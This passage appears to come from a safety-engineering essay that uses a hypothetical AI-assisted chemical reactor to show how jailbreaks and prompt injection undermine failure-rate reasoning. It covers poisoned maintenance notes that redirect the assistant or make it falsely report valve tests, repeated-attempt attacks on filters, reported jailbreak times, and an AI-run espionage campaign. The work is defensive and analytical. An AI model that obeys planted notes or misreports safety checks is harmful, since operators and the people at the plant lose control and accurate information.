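The operator could also make overheating more frequent by asking for every batch to run a little too warm. Suppose engineers expected the reactor to overheat once in ten years, and the only part of the shutdown function that can fail is a valve like the one described earlier, which is tested yearly and fails in about one of every 114 emergencies. They would then expect an accident about once in 1,140 years. If the reactor overheats every month instead, an emergency will almost always occur between a valve failure and the next test, so nearly every dangerous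 failure leads to an accident. At two dangerous failures per million hours, that means about one accident in 60 years. The risk is nearly twenty times higher although nobody has touched the valve, and this ignores the extra wear on the reactor.

The operator cannot stop the shutdown function through the assistant, because nothing connects the two.

A poisoned maintenance note makes more difference because it can give someone control that the plant never meant them to have. A visiting contractor has no access to the control system but can hide instructions in a note that the assistant will read. If the assistant follows them, the contractor gains control over the set point. The operator, who only asked why last night's batch ran warm, may not notice the change.

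The note also stays in the records, so it can have the same effect each time a question leads the assistant to read it, much like a systematic fault. An engineer who looked only at the temperature log could not tell whether the cause was sabotage or a programming error.

The note might even weaken the shutdown function by misleading people. Suppose it causes the assistant to report falsely that a technician has tested the valve this year. If the plant then skips the test, the interval doubles to two years and the valve's average probability of failure rises from 0.0088 to 0.0175, moving the valve from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1. A forged test record could deceive a person too, but that person would have seen the record and could have questioned it.

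### Documented cases

The reactor is hypothetical, but people have used ordinary input to cause harm with real systems. In 2016, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post offensive messages. Qi and colleagues cite Tay as an example of what can happen when casual users supply adversarial input out of curiosity or for amusement.

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack similar to the poisoned note. He showed that prompt injection could expose a user's conversations with Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses, to an outsider.

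Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more serious case. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the group got past the model's safeguards and tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation without human help. Both figures come from Anthropic's own investigation. In its full report, Anthropic calls its protective measures generally effective but says malicious actors continually look for ways around them.

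The espionage campaign is a security matter if classified by intent, but a safety matter if classified by the direction of harm, because the harm went from the model to its surroundings.

Some events in 2026 fit neither "fault" nor "outside attacker". OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes one in which AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test attacked another company's systems.

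None of these cases involved physical injury. They support the claims about input, but they give no basis for estimating how often an assistant like the reactor's would cause an accident.

### Curious users

Many people who try to get past a model's safeguards mean no harm. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 1,166 used a chat assistant at least once a week. A quarter of the 906 regular users in the final sample had tried jailbreaking, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. If the sample is representative, that is about one British adult in eleven.

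The figure covers a wide range of behaviour. Because people may jailbreak a model without knowing the term, the survey asked whether an assistant had ever refused a task and whether the user had then tried to make it comply. The figure would therefore include someone who reworded a harmless question after an overcautious refusal. It also counts attempts, many of which may have failed.

Even so, the result matters for IEC 61508. Ladkin did not count attacks as reasonably foreseeable misuse because they are not common human behaviour, but something that a quarter of regular users have done is common. A bored operator who asks the reactor's assistant for an absurd temperature to see whether it will refuse is therefore engaging in foreseeable misuse. If a hostile operator types the same sentence and the reactor reaches the same temperature, it is malevolent action, for which the standard recommends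 a separate threat analysis.

The classification could also affect who is liable. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American court could hold a company responsible if its model had no safeguards and caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and users had deliberately bypassed its safeguards, the court might decide that the users rather than the company caused the harm. The researchers caution that this area of law is unsettled, partly because the industry has no agreed best practice for resisting such attacks.

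### How far identity checks and narrow formats help

Engineers can restore part of the boundary by checking identity more strictly, for instance by letting operators use the assistant only while they are on shift. This reduces the number of possible attackers and makes a bad request easier to trace, which may deter some people. But *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* warns that connecting a shift database to the control system gives anyone who breaks into the usually less protected office network a path to the controls.

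An identity check also cannot establish what a person intends. An example from Lin and colleagues helps explain why. To detect damage from noise on a line, a sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different answer reveals the damage. An attacker can defeat this by changing the message and calculating a new checksum to match. The sender can prevent that with a message authentication code, which is calculated from the message and a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot produce the right code.

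The example is meant to show that safety and security need different tools. But the security tool, an authentication code, works only while the attacker lacks the key, and the reactor's hostile operator would have it. The code would prove that the operator sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way, but the request would still be dangerous. Digital signatures on maintenance notes have the same limit, since a contractor can sign a poisoned note.

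Narrower input formats are more effective. Suppose operators could change the set point only through a form with five products and 40 temperatures for each. There would be 200 possible requests, and engineers could examine the effect of every one. They could then return to the old division of labour, because an attacker could send only requests they had already considered. But the operators would lose the free-text commands that were part of the reason for buying the assistant. The plant could keep free text for questions and use the form for commands, or it could limit what the assistant can do with any text it reads.

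The argument therefore applies to open-ended input, and a plant can avoid much of the problem by accepting such input only where a mistake would be harmless. The form would not help if operators still relied on the assistant to tell them whether somebody had tested the valve.

### Why two kinds of specialist are still useful

Qi and colleagues want risk management to cover both safety and security, but as distinct objectives rather than one merged discipline. Some critics of jailbreak research say that a jailbroken model's answers are too naive to be dangerous. A specialist who considers only the resulting harm might then lose interest, but a security specialist would still regard the broken safeguard as a failure. Qi and colleagues think this approach is good preparation for more capable models, and the espionage campaign a year later suggests that they were right.

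A single programme can also neglect one of its two objectives. American medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. AI developers have shown a similar imbalance. Qi and colleagues found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times in one 2023 technical report on a language model, and none of the five uses referred to the security of AI.

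The two objectives also sometimes conflict, because training that makes a model harder to attack can make it less accurate for ordinary users. At the reactor, an assistant that had become overcautious might refuse an urgent, legitimate request to lower the temperature. A safety engineer would be more likely than a security engineer to notice this problem.

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which can hide the difference between them. In *此安全非彼安全*, Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University (赵, 2026) proposes a separate word for security in technical writing. He argues that engineers must separate the two ideas before they can study how one affects the other. In his example, a carmaker claims to have dealt with every hazard it has identified in an automated car. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes how the car perceives its surroundings.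 This is a security threat, but it defeats the safety claim. Reviewers with only one word for both might ask whether the hazard analysis was complete and never ask for evidence about the update check.

The carmaker can test that check because a genuine update has a valid signature and a forged one should not, but the reactor's owner has no such test for a sentence typed by an authorised operator. The safety and security teams can keep their own skills and objectives, but they must now work from the same assumptions and evidence.

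The reactor's safety engineers would have to treat every set point the assistant can send as possible in normal operation, and could not estimate the risk of overheating from honest operators' records alone. They would also need to know how easily the security team's testers got past the model's safeguards. The testers would need the process engineers to tell them which temperatures are dangerous. Otherwise they might check whether the assistant refuses to give criminal advice, but not whether it will run the next batch eight degrees warmer.

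## Why failure rates do not measure resistance to an adaptive user

Once the reactor's safety engineers learn how easily testers got past the assistant's safeguards, they will want to use the result in their calculations. Those calculations rely on failure rates, which describe how often a system fails on the inputs it normally receives. An adaptive attacker uses the results of earlier attempts to search for an input that makes the system fail, then reuses it. A safeguard can therefore have a very low failure rate and still give little protection against such an attacker.

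### An average over normal use

Suppose the reactor's owner adds a filter to check every request to the assistant and block any that would overheat the reactor. A reactor needs more protection than a text filter, but the example is simple. Each dangerous request is a demand on the filter, and the filter fails if it lets one through. In honest use, the demands come from mistakes, such as typing 180 degrees instead of 108.

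Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define a program's probability of failure on demand as the probability that it gives a wrong output for an input drawn at random from its operational profile. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs the program receives in use. If P(x) is the probability of input x, and F(x) is 1 when the program fails on x and 0 when it does not, the failure probability is

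p = Σ P(x) F(x), summed over all inputs.

F depends on the program and P on its users, so p can change when only the users do.

Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that engineers can apply a failure rate from past use only if the future profile is identical. Their example is critical software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records usually leave out maintenance sessions, so a customer might calculate a very low failure rate from those records. If the combination occasionally occurs in the customer's plant, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the records. A malicious insider who knows the combination could make the software fail almost all the time.

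The same contrast applies to losses. If L(x) is the loss that input x causes, the expected loss per demand is Σ P(x) L(x), and the worst-case loss is the largest value of L(x). An engineer worried about accidents would choose the design with the lowest expected loss, while one worried about attackers would choose the design with the lowest worst-case loss, a rule called minimax. Qi and colleagues associate the first approach with safety and the second with security, because an attacker may be able to trigger a one-in-a-million failure every time. Suppose one wording gets past the filter and causes £10 million of damage, but honest operators would type it in only one of every million demands. That wording adds £10 to the expected loss per demand, but an attacker who knows it can cause the full £10 million loss at the first attempt.

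Minimax alone is too coarse to compare safeguards. Two filters that can each let through one disastrous request have the same worst case, even if anyone can defeat the first in ten minutes and an expert would need a year to defeat the second.

### Six thousand tests and ten thousand attempts

Suppose the engineers want to show that the filter fails on at most 5×10⁻⁴ of demands, or one in 2,000, which is in the SIL 3 band. They draw dangerous requests at random from the profile of honest mistakes and check whether the filter blocks them. If the true failure probability were p, the filter would pass n independent tests with probability (1−p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, or 6,000 tests for p = 5×10⁻⁴. If the filter passes all 6,000, the engineers can claim 5×10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, because a worse filter would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. For 99% confidence they would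 need about 9,200 tests.

Now suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts against a filter that fails on exactly one in 2,000. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 5×10⁻⁴)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%.

An operator typing one request a minute would need about 21 eight-hour shifts to make 10,000 attempts, while a program sending one a second would need less than three hours. The tests set only an upper limit on the failure probability, so the true probability might be lower. But even if the filter failed on only one request in 20,000, the attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts.

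If honest operators made 10,000 dangerous mistakes, a filter that stops 99.95% of them would miss five on average. An honest operator would then move on to other work, but an attacker can send the successful request again. The attacker would need about 2,000 attempts on average to find a request that gets through, and could then repeat it for the remaining 8,000. The filter would therefore stop only about 20% of the attacker's requests.

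This assumes that the filter always returns the same result for the same text. A general-purpose model often generates its words partly at random, so a jailbreak may work only some of the time. This randomness would help little if the attacker can send the same text again.

### What the independence assumption hides

The 99.3% figure is calculated as if the attacker's requests were random draws from the mistakes of honest operators. Attackers choose their requests, so the true probability can be higher or lower.

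The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds would be lower if the attempts resembled each other. Ten thousand rewordings of one bad idea might all fail for the same reason, so together they would be little more likely to succeed than a single attempt. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, add that attackers will probably try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success should fall as they run out of good ones.

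Learning has the opposite effect. A person guessing a four-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance on the first guess. After 9,000 different wrong guesses, the chance on the next is one in 1,000. Attackers may also invent methods that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that a system under attack never has a fixed operational profile. They thought the two effects might partly cancel out, but said that only experiments could show whether they did.

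Faults also tend to cluster. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites an analysis of a numerical software library in which about 80% of the components had no known defects. A defect in one component therefore suggests more in the same place. An attacker who finds one failure has a reason to look for others nearby, which an honest user lacks.

A more basic problem is that random testing may never reach the inputs an attacker would use. If all 6,000 test requests were written the way operators normally write, they give almost no information about requests written in other ways. The 99.3% is therefore not a forecast for any real attacker, but it does show that a failure rate low enough for occasional accidents can be far too high when an attacker keeps trying, even one with no skill.

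### When rare demands become frequent

The per-demand SIL bands apply only to functions that have to act no more than once a year. A function that has to act more often is in high-demand mode, where the hourly bands apply. An attacker can therefore push a safety function into high-demand mode by making more attempts.

The filter would let a dangerous request through about every 2,000 years if it received one a year, but about every 33 hours if it received one a minute, even if the attacker never repeated a success. The second rate is 0.03 failures per hour, or 3,000 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. To stay within SIL 1, the filter could receive no more than one dangerous request every 50 hours.

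Apart from causing extra wear, more frequent overheating does not make the reactor's shut-off valve fail more often, so its rate never exceeds about two dangerous failures per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. The filter's failure rate has no such limit, because every new request gives the user another chance to find an input that the filter gets wrong.

An owner can limit how many times an attacker can try by capping requests or suspending accounts after several blocked attempts. The attacker's chance of success then depends on how well those limits work and how many accounts the attacker can obtain.

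### Two filters in a row

Redundancy seems to be an easy way to lower failure rates. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests and fail independently, only one dangerous request in 10,000 will get past both, as with two valves on one pipe.

An attacker needs only one request that passes both filters, even if the filters rarely fail together. Even 10,000 random, independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of finding one. If the attacker could work on the filters one at a time, keeping the first success while looking for the second, the expected number of attempts would fall from 10,000 to about 200.

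Independence is doubtful even without an attacker. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separate teams wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the data found that a majority vote among three versions gave five to nine times fewer failures than one version, so redundancy helped, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. Two filters trained on similar examples may well share weaknesses too. If one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past both filters because of a shared weakness, the share that both miss rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

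Engineers can include such shared weaknesses in the calculation. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a method for systems with two particular channels. Channel A does the normal work and may be complex. Channel B only has to bring the system to a safe state, and is simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. If C is the probability of a common cause that defeats both, P_A the probability that A fails, and P_B the probability that B is imperfect, the estimated probability of a dangerous failure is

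C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

This is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect channel B always fails when channel A does. In the chapter's example, C is 10⁻⁵, and P_A and P_B are both 10⁻³. The result is about 1.1×10⁻⁵, most of which comes from the common cause.

The formula is for random demands, but it also helps to explain which barriers are worth having against an attacker. If an attacker can make channel A fail at will, P_A becomes 1 and the result rises to about 10⁻³, roughly 90 times higher. Channel B still helps because P_B is the probability that it has any faults, not how often normal use triggers them. If it has none, even a long search will not find one. This calculation leaves C unchanged, which favours the defender, because an attacker could also look for a common cause.

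A general-purpose model can only serve as channel A. The reactor's separate shutdown function is a much better candidate for channel B, although the attacker might still physically sabotage it or persuade people to skip its tests.

### What "proven in use" would require

Suppliers sometimes argue that their software is reliable because it has run for a long time without trouble. IEC 61508 calls such software "proven in use" and gives guidance on how much experience is enough. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, nearly 500,000 hours without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software meets the weakest hourly target, one failure in 100,000 hours. A single installation would need more than 50 years to run that long.

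Thousands of people use a popular assistant at once, so it could accumulate the required operating time in a day. But Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will work for two hours. One reason is that a program can keep state, which is information from earlier inputs. In their example, a program counts its runs and fails when the counter overflows on run 65,536, after 65,535 correct results.

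A conversation with an assistant also has state, because the model's answer depends on what came before. Ladkin and Littlewood handle programs with state by treating the whole sequence of inputs since the last reset as a single input. For an assistant, that would be the entire conversation. Long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so a supplier could hardly show that future conversations will have the same distribution as past ones.

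The other conditions are also hard to meet. The software must stay the same throughout, but developers frequently update their models and filters, and each change would restart the count. Somebody must also have detected every failure. Honest operators may report a dangerous answer, but a successful attacker has reason to keep quiet, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that the owner may never see some breaches. The safeguards may therefore have failed even if there are no known jailbreaks.

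Relaxing the conditions slightly would not solve the problem, because software can behave very differently on two nearly identical inputs. In a mailing-list post, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Bishop (2013) recalled his own research, which found that a radically different profile could increase the failure rate massively. He also found that engineers could make the rate much less sensitive to the change by testing all branches of the program fairly. This helps with conventional software, but a neural network runs much the same code for every input, so covering its branches would reveal little about how it responds to different requests.

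Engineers disagree about whether to assign failure rates to software. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence, while the aviation software standard DO-178C says that current methods do not give results people can be confident in. Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C, and Ladkin and Littlewood defend the use of statistics under strict conditions. An adaptive user breaks those conditions, so even Ladkin and Littlewood's argument does not apply to jailbreaks.

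### Effort in place of time

Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring a system's security by the effort an attacker spends instead of by hours of operation. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, so its hours of operation reveal little about its strength. Effort can include time, money, skill and practice on a different system. It can also include a bribe, which takes no time to offer but is more likely to work if it is larger. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* adds computing time and the attacker's education to the list.

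If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's strength is described by

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that it withstands an attack of effort e. For example, if R is 0.9 at ten expert hours, nine out of ten such attacks fail. This keeps the strength of the system separate from the behaviour of its attackers. An owner who wants to know the number of breaches per year must also estimate how much effort people will spend on attacks in a year.

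The simplest assumption is that each extra hour has the same chance of success, so R(e) = e^(−λe) and the average effort to a breach is 1/λ. If attackers are also independent, a thousand people spending one hour each are as dangerous as one person spending a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this. A thousand curious users who all know the same few tricks may achieve less than one expert, but a thousand who share their results may achieve more. R(e) may also never reach zero, because some systems might withstand unlimited effort, as a faultless channel B would.

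Littlewood and colleagues wanted "tame" attackers to try breaking into real systems under observation. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues ran the experiments that followed and, in *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995), investigated how to measure both the effort and the reward. The reward matters because it affects how long people will keep trying. A bored operator may stop trying to get past the filter after ten minutes, but one with a serious grudge might continue for weeks. Attack feasibility ratings, such as those for road vehicles, score similar factors but can be based on an analyst's judgement alone.

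For AI models, the number of attempts is a convenient measure of effort. Testers can plot the share of attacks that succeed within one attempt, ten attempts, a hundred and so on. The curve contains information that a single success rate leaves out. Suppose 1% of first attempts succeed. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. If instead 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 1% however many times the attacker repeats a request.

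### Expert hours to a jailbreak

Testers can also measure how long a skilled person needs to get past a system's safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gives such times for leading AI systems. The Institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. To find one for requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes with one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, with another released six months later.

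Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's team of attackers, called attack time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) and said the team was working on better ones.

| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | AI Security Institute |
| Two categories of request to one model | 10 minutes, for other harmful requests | About 5 hours, for biological misuse | Davies |
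| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |

The second row shows why a model should not be given a single score. Developers have worked hardest on a narrow group of biological requests, and a safeguard built for those may have no effect on other requests. A good result on the biological requests would give the reactor's owner no reason to expect the assistant to refuse a dangerous set point.

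More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack either. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The Institute attributes most of the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards. Developers can therefore improve resistance by working on it, but buyers cannot assume that a newer or more capable model is more resistant.

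In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the Institute's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The result suggests that strong resistance is no longer limited to biology, although the team still got past the safeguards. The seven-hour test involved a different category of request, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards have weakened since then.

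A single attack time is also weak evidence of how long a system usually resists attack. If each extra hour had the same chance of success, one breach after seven hours would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. The 40-fold difference between the two systems is better evidence of improvement. If they were equally strong, the second time would be at least 40 times the first in only about one comparison in 41. However, the Institute chose this pair as an example of progress, so a large gap is less surprising. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

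### Automated attackers and shared results

An expert's time is a good measure of effort only if attackers need an expert. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak, so its figure may understate how well the safeguard holds against most people. Automation could make the same figure overstate the protection, even if the safeguard has not changed, because an attacker with an automated tool mainly spends computing time and money. The New York Times describes the Institute's testers using a program to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot that had refused to help with a biological weapon, until it gave them instructions. In February 2026, the Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

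Attackers can also reuse each other's work. The 10-minute attack was already public, whereas the testers had to develop the seven-hour attack. The 40-fold difference therefore partly reflects the time saved by using a known method. If somebody published the newer jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes, and R(e) for the same system would fall sharply. Even failed attempts help other attackers, just as a list of 9,000 wrong codes would help the next person guess the right one.

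How long the damage lasts depends on how quickly the developer finds and fixes the weakness. The Institute shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems it finds. They cannot fix copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded to run on their own computers. Users of these copies can also switch off separate filters and cheaply undo the model's training to refuse. According to Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

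Attacks also improve. Qi and colleagues cite several studies in which a single attack adapted to a defence undid much of the defence's apparent success. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time developers have made progress. The time an attack took in testing is therefore out of date once better methods appear, much as a failure rate is once the users change. A useful result would include the date, the testers' skill, the tools and number of attempts they had, and whether they started from known attacks. Estimating harm from it would also require evidence of how many people would make that effort and what they could do once they succeeded.

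## Analysing hazards and threats together

The time an attacker needs to get past the assistant's safeguards matters only if something dangerous can follow. Engineers use hazard analysis to identify what can follow, and researchers have extended the main methods to cover deliberate causes. Most of these methods start from a list of connections, components or attacks, and open-ended input makes some of those lists impossible to finish.

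### Guide words for deliberate causes

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a drawing of the system one connection at a time, applying guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to whatever passes along it. For every deviation that makes sense, they record its causes, its consequences and what to do about it. At the reactor, "more" applied to the set point means too high a temperature, and "late" means a change that arrives after the batch needed it.

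Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, describe a security-informed version. It adds guide words for security, includes security experts in the team and counts malicious acts as possible causes. The team must also decide how capable an attacker to assume, because that determines which causes are credible. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) mentions a similar extension for the process industry.

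Bloomfield and colleagues tried their version on a self-driving research vehicle, focusing on the connections to machine-learning components. They assumed an expert attacker who knew the vehicle in detail, because anyone can buy a car once it is on sale and practise on it. On one connection, they found that either a hardware fault or an attack could contribute to the same hazard, in which the vehicle makes emergency stops too often. They recommended checking that the camera feed is live and the picture good enough. Those checks would detect a failed camera whether a fault or an attack had disabled it, but they would not detect a clear picture of the wrong scene.

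HAZOP relies on guide words to describe how the contents of a connection might deviate. This works for a temperature, but a sentence can't usefully be "more" or "less". The guide word "other than" covers any text that nobody expected an operator to type, but it gives the team nothing specific to examine. A HAZOP of the reactor is therefore more useful on the assistant's output, where the set points are numbers, than on the operator's input.

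### Failure modes and vulnerabilities

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects upwards through the system. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) explain in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* that analysts usually rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three ratings to rank the failures. A severe failure (9) that is rare (2) and moderately hard to detect (5) scores 90. If an attacker could cause this failure at will, an occurrence rating of 10 would raise the score to 450. But the occurrence rating describes faults, as Nigam and colleagues point out, so it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

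Failure mode, vulnerability and effects analysis (FMVEA) assesses failures and attacks together, following steps set out in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017). Analysts list the components, choose one, and identify its failure modes and threat modes. They work out the effect of each mode and rate its severity. They then look for failure causes, vulnerabilities and possible attackers, and rate the probability. For an attack, the probability rating is the sum of four ratings, which cover the attacker's motivation and capabilities and the system's reachability and unusualness. Analysts multiply the probability rating by the severity rating to get the risk number.

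The attack "probability" is a score, and adding ratings to get it can hide large differences. Suppose each rating runs from 1 to 3, and two operators differ only in motivation. One is curious and gets a 1, while the other wants to hurt somebody and gets a 3. If the other three ratings add up to 7, the totals are 8 and 10, so the hostile operator's risk number is only a quarter higher.

FMVEA also assumes that analysts can list what each component does and how it can go wrong. That list is short for the shut-off valve, but the assistant has a function for every request operators make, so a threat mode such as "gives a wrong answer" could cover almost anything.

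### Trees of faults and attacks

A fault tree has an accident at the top, and an attack tree has the attacker's goal. Both use gates to join the events below. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to combine fault trees and attack trees. One method puts an attack tree beneath a basic event in the fault tree, such as a failed door lock, to show how someone could cause that event. Its developers used it to study a toxic spill at a chemical plant. Component fault trees mix faults and attacks freely, and existing fault-tree software can still process them. Attack-fault trees also handle timing and the cost of an attack.

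At the reactor, an accident requires overheating AND a stuck valve. Suppose that in a given year a cooling fault has a 4% chance of causing overheating and an honest mistake has a 6% chance. If the two are independent, the OR gate gives an overheating probability of 4% + 6% − 0.24%, or about 9.8%. Multiplying this by the valve's failure probability of 0.0088 gives about one accident in 1,160 years.

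The OR gate works differently in an attack tree. Suppose an attacker can try a direct request, with a 50% chance of success, or a poisoned maintenance note, with a 30% chance. An attack tree usually gives the gate the higher value, 50%, on the assumption that the attacker will choose the better method. But an adaptive attacker can try the second method after the first fails. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 65%.

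The developers of one component fault tree method argued that an attack is very unlikely to cause harm if the harm also requires several improbable, independent failures. This is reasonable for a single attempt, but not for repeated attempts, such as an operator making a reactor overheat every month.

Engineers could cover all jailbreaks, including those nobody has thought of, with one event in the tree, "the operator finds a request that works". But the tree would not help them estimate that event's probability, so they would have to get it from attack testing.

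### Looking for unsafe control actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by identifying what the system must not do. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents often happen even when every component works as specified. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's landing legs and software both behaved as their designers expected. But the legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded during the descent, and the software responded by shutting off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

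STPA has four steps:

1. Identify the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
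4. Write loss scenarios that explain why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe command might not take effect.

*A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) illustrates the last type in step 3 with a reconnaissance mission. A turn is an ordinary manoeuvre, but the aircraft may stall if the turn lasts too long.

In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), Young and Leveson adapted the method to security as STPA-Sec. They wanted analysts to spend less time on threats and more on the system structure that lets a threat cause a loss. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), the basic steps are the same, but analysts identify vulnerabilities instead of hazards in the first step.

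Leveson and Thomas leave steps 2 and 3 unchanged for security. Analysts consider the adversary in step 4, when they ask how somebody could fake, alter, block or intercept a command or its feedback. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes may fail to act on landing because their controller wrongly registers the aircraft as still in the air. The unsafe control action is the same whether the error arose because the wheels were sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly or because an attacker faked the wheel-speed signal.

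Analysts using STPA consider the worst case, so they may not drop an unsafe command just because a safeguard exists. This is useful for a general-purpose model because they can't dismiss a dangerous set point on the ground that the developer trained the model to refuse it. STPA also doesn't require a list of possible inputs, but it does require a list of control actions. That list is easy to make for the reactor's assistant, which can only change the set point. For an assistant that could also write and run its own programs, the list would be open-ended, and step 3 would have the same problem as the other methods.

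### The reactor's assistant

The losses at the reactor are injury, damage to the plant and spoiled batches. Two hazards could lead to them. The reactor could become hotter than the safe limit for the product inside it, or it could run with a shut-off valve that is overdue for its test. A jailbreak is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, so it belongs in step 4.

In the control structure, commands pass from the operator through the assistant to the control system, and temperature readings return by the same route. The operator's console is a second path for commands. A maintenance supervisor orders the valve tests and relies on the assistant's summaries to know when one is due.

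The maintenance notes are harder to classify. The diagram shows them as information rather than as commands or feedback, but a poisoned note can act as a command. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing commands with feedback rarely spoils an analysis, because the later steps examine both. Here that safeguard depends on the analysts asking whether a note could contain an instruction as well as a false fact.

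Step 3 produces at least one unsafe control action of each type:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not send a lower set point when the operator asks for one because the reactor is overheating | It must pass on such a request within a fixed time |
| Given | It sends a set point above the limit for the product in the reactor | It must not exceed that limit |
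| Wrong time or order | It sends the next product's higher set point before the current batch has left | It must wait until the reactor is empty |
| Too long or too short | It keeps a temporary warm-up setting after the warm-up should have ended | It must end the setting on time |

Each constraint rules out an unsafe action, regardless of what the operator wanted. *SAFE and Secure* formalises this separation in another hazard analysis method by letting analysts describe what an error does to a component without specifying its cause.

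The maintenance supervisor's commands need the same analysis. Failing to order a valve test when one is due is unsafe, and a false summary from the assistant could cause the supervisor to make that mistake.

### Honest, careless and hostile operators

The operator's intent becomes relevant in step 4. For example, the assistant could send a set point that is too high for any of these reasons:

- An honest operator asks it to prepare the usual batch, but it reads an old note and uses the temperature for a different product.
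- A careless operator types 180 degrees instead of 108 and confirms the change without reading it.
- A hostile operator asks for 180 degrees on purpose, and tries again if the assistant refuses.

A visiting contractor could cause the same result through an honest operator by leaving a poisoned note. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to AI, adds that a hazard can arise when a correct command is not carried out properly. At the reactor, the assistant might send the right set point, but the control system might fail to apply it.

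The constraint on temperature is the same for all three operators, but some ways of enforcing it work for only some of them:

| Measure | Honest or careless operator | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|
| The control system rejects any set point above the product's limit | Stops the mistake | Stops the attack, unless the operator can change which product is on record |
| The operator must confirm every increase | Catches some mistakes | Has no effect, because the operator will confirm it |
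| A second person must approve every increase | Catches more mistakes | Works unless the two collude or the second person approves without checking |
| The supervisor takes test dates from the technicians' original records | Prevents errors in the assistant's summaries | Works unless the operator can alter those records |

To fill in the last column, the plant needs a threat model that specifies who can alter the product record, whether two employees might collude, and how long someone would keep trying. Analysts can use STPA-Sec to find where to ask such questions, but not to answer them.

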